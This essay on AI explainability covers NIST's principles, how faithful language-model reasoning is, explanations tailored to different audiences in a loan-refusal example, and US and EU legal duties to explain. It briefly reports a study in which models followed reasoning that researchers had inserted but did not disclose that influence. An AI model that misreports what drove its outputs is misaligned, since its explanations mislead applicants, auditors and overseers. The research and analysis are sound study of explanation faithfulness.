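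Explanations can be useful even when they are incomplete. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) describes tests in which language models predicted how other models would behave, with and without those models' explanations of their own behaviour. The explanations raised the accuracy of the predictions by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. For the best models, they corrected about a third of the wrong predictions. If the bank's model gave a missed payment as its reason for refusing someone, a reader could reasonably expect it to treat a similar applicant with no missed payments more favourably, but would sometimes be wrong.

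Written reasoning therefore satisfies NIST's Explanation principle whenever someone can access it. It is often meaningful to a lay reader, though its length can be a problem. In Young's tests, the typical text ran from 827 tokens for one model to 3,818 for another. Written reasoning does not automatically satisfy Explanation Accuracy, so someone has to test each claim that matters. It also does not show that a system meets the Knowledge Limits principle, since a model can write a detailed argument for a wrong answer.

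### NIST's human baseline

People's accounts of their own decisions are also unreliable. Phillips and colleagues reviewed the evidence for comparison with AI systems and concluded that people do not reliably meet the Explanation Accuracy principle. People often decide first and find reasons afterwards. They are poor at reporting which facial features they use to recognise someone. Having to put a judgement into words can also make the judgement worse. For example, people detect lies more accurately when they are not asked outright whether someone is lying.

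In experiments on choice blindness, people defend choices they did not make. In a study that Lars Hall and colleagues published in 2010, shoppers tasted two jams or smelled two teas and picked their favourite. The researchers secretly switched the samples, then asked the shoppers to try their choice again and explain it. The shoppers noticed no more than a third of the switches. In 2012, Hall and colleagues reported a similar experiment in which they secretly reversed two of the answers people had just given to a survey of moral opinions. In that study, 69% of participants missed at least one reversal, and many argued for the opposite of their original view.

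*Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) describes a comparable experiment with language models. Researchers inserted a thought into a model's reasoning, for instance that it should avoid naming Einstein because pseudo-scientific groups had co-opted his name. They then checked whether the model followed the thought and whether it disclosed the influence. The main finding was that the reasoning shaped the models' outputs but the models did not acknowledge it.

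People and models fail in similar ways, but not necessarily equally often. Choice-blindness experiments count how many people miss a switch, while hint experiments count how many texts mention an influence, so comparing the shoppers' one-third with the 69.7% in Young's tests can't show whether people or models are more honest. The causes may also differ, since a shopper is misled about which jam she chose, while a model in a hint test has the hint in its prompt.

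The comparison undermines the assumption that a bank loses a dependable explanation when it replaces a loan officer with a language model. The officer may have refused an applicant because of her accent and sincerely believed that the reason was her missed payment. But the comparison doesn't justify accepting inaccurate explanations from machines. Phillips and colleagues note that people disagree about whether machines should meet a higher standard than humans, and they offer human performance only as a baseline. US credit law requires accurate reasons whether a person or a machine makes the decision.

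A model is also easier to test than a loan officer. The bank can run its model on two versions of an application as often as it likes, while an officer cannot forget the first version before assessing the second. Suppose the model refuses the applicant in 18 of 20 runs with her real file, but in 3 of 20 when the bank removes only the missed payment. Those results would be better evidence for the reason in her letter than anything the model wrote about itself.

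## Whether one notion of explanation can serve every audience

An auditor could use a result such as 18 refusals in 20 runs, but an applicant deciding what to do next would probably want something else. In NIST's report, Phillips and colleagues accept that different users will need different types of explanation, writing that "one-size-fits-all explanations do not exist". Yet they define "explanation" only once, assuming that a single definition can cover all the types. A reader could agree that explanations have to vary and still doubt that one definition is enough.

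### Purposes and styles

Phillips and colleagues describe explanations by their purpose and style. The purpose is the reason someone asks for an explanation, or the question it should answer. A system's builder may want to debug the model or evaluate its training data, while a regulator may want to know whether the system meets the rules. The style is the way the system delivers the explanation, and it has three elements:

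- Level of detail, from sparse to extensive. "System processes slowed because of overheating" is sparse, and a full report on how the system works is extensive.
- Degree of interaction, from a fixed statement to a conversation.
- Format, such as text, speech, a graph, or an alert like a siren or flashing light.

An explanation's audience influences its purpose, which in turn influences its style. An engineer tracing a fault may need a long technical account of the system's internal steps and have time to study it. Phillips and colleagues add that people's needs change as they gain experience, so a loan officer may want a different explanation in her first week than she does a year later.

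Martens and colleagues list five purposes: winning acceptance for a system, justifying individual decisions, revealing faulty reasoning, improving the model, and helping people learn over the long term. These purposes can conflict. If the bank's agent has used the wrong person's credit record, an explanation that reveals the mistake will not make applicants more willing to accept the agent. Some explanations also serve no purpose. Martens and colleagues imagine a card company that explains all of its 100 million daily transactions, including those it did not flag as fraud, at a cent each. It would spend $1 million a day, mostly on explanations customers do not want.

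Researchers have tested some styles of explanation much more than others. *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (Zhang, An and colleagues, 2025) reviews 100 articles that reported 121 user studies. The reviewers could classify 86 explanation designs, of which 44 were interactive and 42 were fixed. Only one article tested spoken explanations, which a driver or a blind applicant might need.

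### One refusal explained four times

The bank's original formula is simple enough to show how an explanation changes with its audience. The four explanations below are all about the applicant who earns $40,000, has missed one payment and has two years of credit history. The other details are invented.

For a developer checking that the software works:

> The score is z = −2 + 0.5(4) − 0.8(1) + 0.2(2) = −0.4, which gives a probability of 0.401. This is below the cut-off of 0.5, so the result is a refusal. All inputs are present and within the range of the training data. With missed payments set to 0, z = 0.4 and the result is an approval.

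For a loan officer reviewing the refusal at the applicant's request:

> The model gave this application a probability of 0.40. Compared with our average applicant, her missed payment lowered her score the most, followed by her short credit history. Without the missed payment, the model would have approved her. Please check that the missed payment is really hers.

For the applicant:

> We refused your application mainly because of a missed payment and a short credit history. We would have approved it if you had missed no payments. If you think our records are wrong, you can ask for a member of staff to review the decision within 30 days.

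For a regulator inspecting the bank's refusals:

> From January to March, the model refused 1,240 of 3,100 applicants. Each letter gives the two factors that lowered the applicant's score the most, compared with the average for all applicants. In the case you selected, these were missed payments (−0.8) and credit history (−0.6). We recalculated the reasons in 200 letters and found no errors.

| | Developer | Loan officer | Applicant | Regulator |
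|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main question | Did the software work? | Should I overrule the refusal? | Why did the bank refuse me, and what can I do? | Does the bank give the right reasons? |
| The missed payment counted against her | Included | Included | Included | Included |
| Without it, the bank would have approved her | Included | Included | Included | – |
| Her score or probability | Both | Probability | – | – |
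| Results for other applicants | – | – | – | Included |

Every version includes the refusal and the effect of the missed payment. Everything specific to her comes from the same calculation, and no version contradicts another.

This consistency depends partly on using the same reference person in every version. If the bank compared her with the average applicant in the officer's version and with the average approved applicant in her letter, only the letter would give her income as a main reason. Both accounts would be true, but if she phoned to ask about her income, the officer would have no record that it was a main reason.

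### A single broad definition

All four versions are explanations under NIST's definition, so the bank can keep one record of each decision and check every version against it.

However, the definition alone gives no reason to prefer one version to another. NIST leaves that to the Meaningful principle, under which the bank chooses its own audience.

The officer's version is a hard case even if the bank names the applicant as the audience. It is true and the applicant could understand it, but she would not learn from it that she can ask for a review. Phillips and colleagues would have to appeal to the Meaningful principle again to fault it, because the definition does not mention her purpose.

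### A definition with blanks to fill in

One could also keep a single definition but build the audience and purpose into it. Zhang and colleagues sorted the wording of published definitions under five headings. They used the headings for analysis, but the bank could use them as a form. For the refused applicant, it might write:

- Where: a refused loan application.
- Why: so that she can check her record, ask for a review or qualify next time.
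- For whom: someone with no training in statistics.
- What: the two main reasons, and one change that would have reversed the refusal.
- How: a short letter.

Some definitions already leave the audience to be specified. Köhl and others' 2019 definition for software engineers has blanks for the target group, the aspect and the context. Gyevnar and colleagues propose that an explainable AI system should explain an AI system's output to "clearly defined stakeholders" in a relevant and accurate manner, using partly or fully automated methods. This leaves the audience open but always requires accuracy. Their definition is much narrower than NIST's. It would exclude a record of the bank's training data, which does not explain an output, and a letter that the loan officer wrote without automated help.

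A form makes omissions visible, but people still have to fill it in carefully. In the definitions that Zhang and colleagues collected, the most common words for the audience were "user" and "human". Only 34 of the 121 studies reported how much participants knew about AI, and 57 reported how much they knew about the subject, such as medicine or law. Of those 57 studies, 35 used experts in the subject and only two used people with no knowledge of it. There is therefore less evidence about people like the loan applicant than one might expect from 121 studies.

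Explainers could also abuse some of the blanks. A bank could enter "so that she does not complain" as the purpose and write a letter that achieves it. This is a good reason to set the accuracy requirement in the definition, as Gyevnar and colleagues do, instead of letting the explainer decide how much accuracy the audience needs.

### Separate concepts for separate needs

Broniatowski would separate explanation, which describes the mechanism, from interpretation, which gives the meaning. He expects this to help with standards, because engineers could then test a system's technical features separately from the requirements that follow from its purpose.

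Broniatowski concludes that no single measure of explainability or interpretability applies to everyone, partly from evidence that people differ in how they use detail and gist. People who are good with numbers can make sense of percentages and fractions, and are less prone to statistical bias. People who enjoy mental effort are more likely to give consistent answers when a researcher words the same risky choice in several ways. He suggests that there may still be a measure for each audience, based on the skills and traits its members are likely to have.

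These differences don't neatly match the division between experts and laypeople. In one of Broniatowski's examples, a social media company has to choose among several models that detect malicious accounts. One has perfect precision, meaning that every account it flagged was malicious. An inexperienced student might choose it for that reason, while an experienced modeller would find the figure "too good to be true" and suspect a fault. The expert can understand the detail but decides from the gist. Similarly, the bank's developer might want a one-line summary first, while an applicant who is an accountant might want the arithmetic.

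Gleaves, Schwartz and Broniatowski (2020), in *The Role of Individual User Differences in Interpretable and Explainable Machine Learning*, looked for the distinction in users' experience. They recruited data scientists and specialists in fields such as botany and counter-terrorism to try prototype systems that built machine-learning models automatically. Of 86 recruits, 43 finished at least one test and answered a long survey about it. Gleaves and colleagues then used factor analysis, which groups questions that people tend to answer similarly.

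Making sense of a system's output and explaining how the system produced it emerged as separate factors, with a correlation of only 0.33. The researchers looked for traits that predicted each factor among the 38 people who also completed tests of skills and personality. People who scored higher on numeracy and on resisting a tempting wrong answer found the output easier to make sense of. Those abilities did not help predict whether people could explain how the system worked. The researchers had also expected data science expertise and a liking for mental effort to help people make sense of output, but their analysis selected neither as a predictor.

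This supports the distinction only weakly. Forty-three people are very few for a factor analysis of 39 survey questions. They also rated their own understanding, so someone who confidently misread a result would have scored well. One question, about explaining the reasoning behind a prediction, belonged to both factors, which suggests that users do not always separate the two as Broniatowski does.

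Broniatowski, Reyna and colleagues later planned a more direct test of the idea, described in *Evaluating the Explainability and Interpretability of AI Systems*. Medical students, residents and senior doctors would each decide whether to prescribe antibiotics to eight imaginary emergency patients. Most would first receive an account of one of two simple models, a logistic regression or a decision tree. The account would give the exact details, the gist from a computer scientist's perspective, or the gist from a clinician's perspective. A control group would have no model.

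Broniatowski and colleagues would record how well participants thought they understood the model, whether they followed it, and which gist statements they agreed with. They expect experienced doctors to rely more on gist and to be less influenced by the model. They also expect people with a weaker grasp of the gist to defer to the model even when it is wrong. These predictions were untested when they presented the design, because they had not yet piloted the study.

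The design shows a limit of having only two concepts, explanation and interpretation. It requires two gists of the same model because computer scientists and clinicians care about different things. We therefore still have to specify the audience for an interpretation, as we do for an explanation.

### Whom explanations serve in practice

*Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues, 2019) reported that most of the explanation tools organisations used served machine-learning engineers who were debugging models, and few served the people whom the models affected. A follow-up paper, *Machine Learning Explainability for External Stakeholders* (2020), described a day-long workshop on the problem with academics, policymakers and industry experts. It also found that much of the research had yet to reach end users or regulators.

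Language models have since made it easy to give anyone an explanation in ordinary sentences, but someone still has to decide what it should contain. That person is often a developer, and according to *Policy alone is probably not the solution* (Nahar, Omar and colleagues, 2025), developers rarely have training in explaining things to non-technical audiences. The paper reports a large controlled experiment on whether written policies helped developers design explanations for end users.

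*Beyond Accuracy, SHAP, and Anchors* (2025), another version of the paper, reports that changing the policy's goals made very little difference to the explanations. A more comprehensive policy led some participants to include more information, but did not generally improve quality. The researchers attribute this partly to a failure to imagine the end user, and recommend teaching future developers to consider what that person knows and might need. If they are right, a bank that names applicants as the audience on a form may get much the same letter as before. It would probably learn more by showing a draft to some applicants.

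An explanation that reads well can also mislead experts and laypeople. Digital Health Insights, a trade publication, describes a study in *Nature Medicine* in which primary care doctors and laypeople diagnosed skin lesions from images. Some saw only an AI prediction, while others also got a language model's written explanation or pictures of similar conditions. AI information that sounded authoritative was very persuasive, and adding an explanation may sometimes have done more harm than good.

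### What lenders must explain by law

Legal duties are a useful test of the three approaches because each duty has to specify who can demand an explanation and what it must contain. Gyevnar and colleagues point out that European law treats transparency as a means to other ends, such as accountability, whereas computer scientists often treat it as an end in itself.

| Rule | What the explanation covers | Who receives it | Who must give it |
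|---|---|---|---|
| US Regulation B | Output: the principal reasons for the refusal | The applicant | The lender |
| EU data protection law, as the Court of Justice read it in case C-203/22 | Decision process: how the system used her data to reach the result | The person whose data the system used | The organisation responsible for the automated decision |
| Article 86 of the EU AI Act | Both: the AI system's role in the procedure, and the main elements of the decision | The person affected | The organisation using the system |

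Regulation B requires accuracy but little detail. The official commentary says the lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. It can write "length of residence" without adding that hers was too short. The commentary also advises that more than four reasons are unlikely to help her. The letter to the refused applicant above goes further by telling her what would have reversed the decision.

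The European case, decided in February 2025, was the dispute over a €10-a-month phone contract. It concerned the right under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision. When Gyevnar and colleagues wrote in 2023, scholars still disagreed about whether this amounted to a right to an explanation. Some warned that it might be an illusion, because a company could provide an explanation that nobody could use to challenge the result.

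The court confirmed the right and tied it to the person's ability to contest the decision. She can demand an account of the decision process in her own case, so a general record of how the company built its model would probably not be enough.

Article 86 is broader because it also covers the organisation's procedure. The bank would have to tell the applicant with an income of $45,000 that the model had scored her application as borderline, and that a loan officer had then refused it because her job contract was about to end. The article applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right. The GDPR right covers decisions based solely on automated processing, so Article 86 may matter most when a person makes the final decision.

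When people can start using Article 86 is open to argument. Most of the AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026, according to the timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), last updated in October 2026. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed many of the rules on high-risk systems to 2 December 2027. These include systems that assess people's creditworthiness, according to Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026).

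The postponement covers sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Article 86 is in the ninth chapter, so on this reading it has applied since August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk are postponed. A lender could therefore argue that the right has no practical effect until 2 December 2027.

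NIST's definition covers what all three rules require, but a model card alone would meet the definition without satisfying any of the rules. Broniatowski's two concepts fit the rules less well, because Regulation B and the European judgment entitle ordinary applicants to facts about the mechanism, while he would usually give them an interpretation.

A definition with blanks for the audience and content fits best, because each rule fills them in differently but all require an account of what actually happened. The rules also show that the five headings lack a blank for who has to give the explanation. The Austrian customer had dealt with the phone company, but the scoring company knew how the assessment worked. One notion of explanation can therefore serve every audience if whoever writes the rule or contract fills in these blanks rather than leaving them to the explainer.

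### When tailoring becomes selective disclosure

Tailoring an explanation means leaving things out, and the organisation that does so may benefit. Martens and colleagues imagine that a manufacturer's autonomous vehicle has an accident. The manufacturer publishes explanations that blame poor road conditions or human error, each of which could be correct, but doesn't mention that the vehicle braked late. A bank whose language model had followed the branch manager's note could tell its auditor about the note but tell the applicant only about her missed payment.

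An explanation can also leave things out for legitimate reasons, such as keeping a model secret. Phillips and colleagues advise managing the risk of exposure differently for outside customers and internal staff. In another example from Martens and colleagues, a card company explains that it flagged a payment because the amount was round. Fraudsters who learn this can avoid round amounts.

A shared accuracy requirement solves part of the problem because it rules out false explanations for any audience, and it can also rule out misleading simplifications. *An Explanation User Interface for Artificial Intelligence–Supported Mechanical Ventilation Optimization for Clinicians* describes a design that used simple rules to approximate a model that advised on ventilator settings. Physicians unanimously objected that less expert users might learn incorrect or unvalidated rules from it, and one wrote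 "false security". The researchers then left the design out when they consulted nurses. The physicians' concern was reasonable, but it meant that one audience decided what another could see before the second could comment.

Choosing the gist raises a similar problem, because a gist can influence what people do. *Impact of gist intervention on automated system interpretability and user decision making* cites a study of icon arrays, which are grids of small symbols that show how common an outcome is. The arrays increased patients' willingness to take a new medication most when they included the gist of its risks and benefits, especially among patients with low numeracy. Greater willingness does not show that the patients understood the medication better. A bank could likewise tell a refused applicant either "you were slightly too risky for us" or "one missed payment made the difference". Both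 are true, but the second is more likely to make her check her credit record.

An explanation can be accurate but one-sided, and Phillips and colleagues give no rule for deciding when an omission is too important. US credit law does. Under the official commentary on Regulation B, a lender may leave out minor reasons for its decision but not a principal one, even if the applicant may not see why that factor matters. If a manager's note was a principal reason for refusing credit, the letter to the applicant has to include it.

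The European court also limited companies' control over what they withhold. A company that considers part of the information a trade secret must give that part to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person can see. Martens and colleagues support a related proposal that would require developers to tell regulators in advance about the risks and harms of their explanations.

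The bank could make such checks easier by keeping every version of each explanation. If the loan officer's version gave the manager's note as the main reason and the applicant's letter omitted it, a regulator comparing the two would see the difference. But the regulator would have to test the model itself to find a factor missing from every version.
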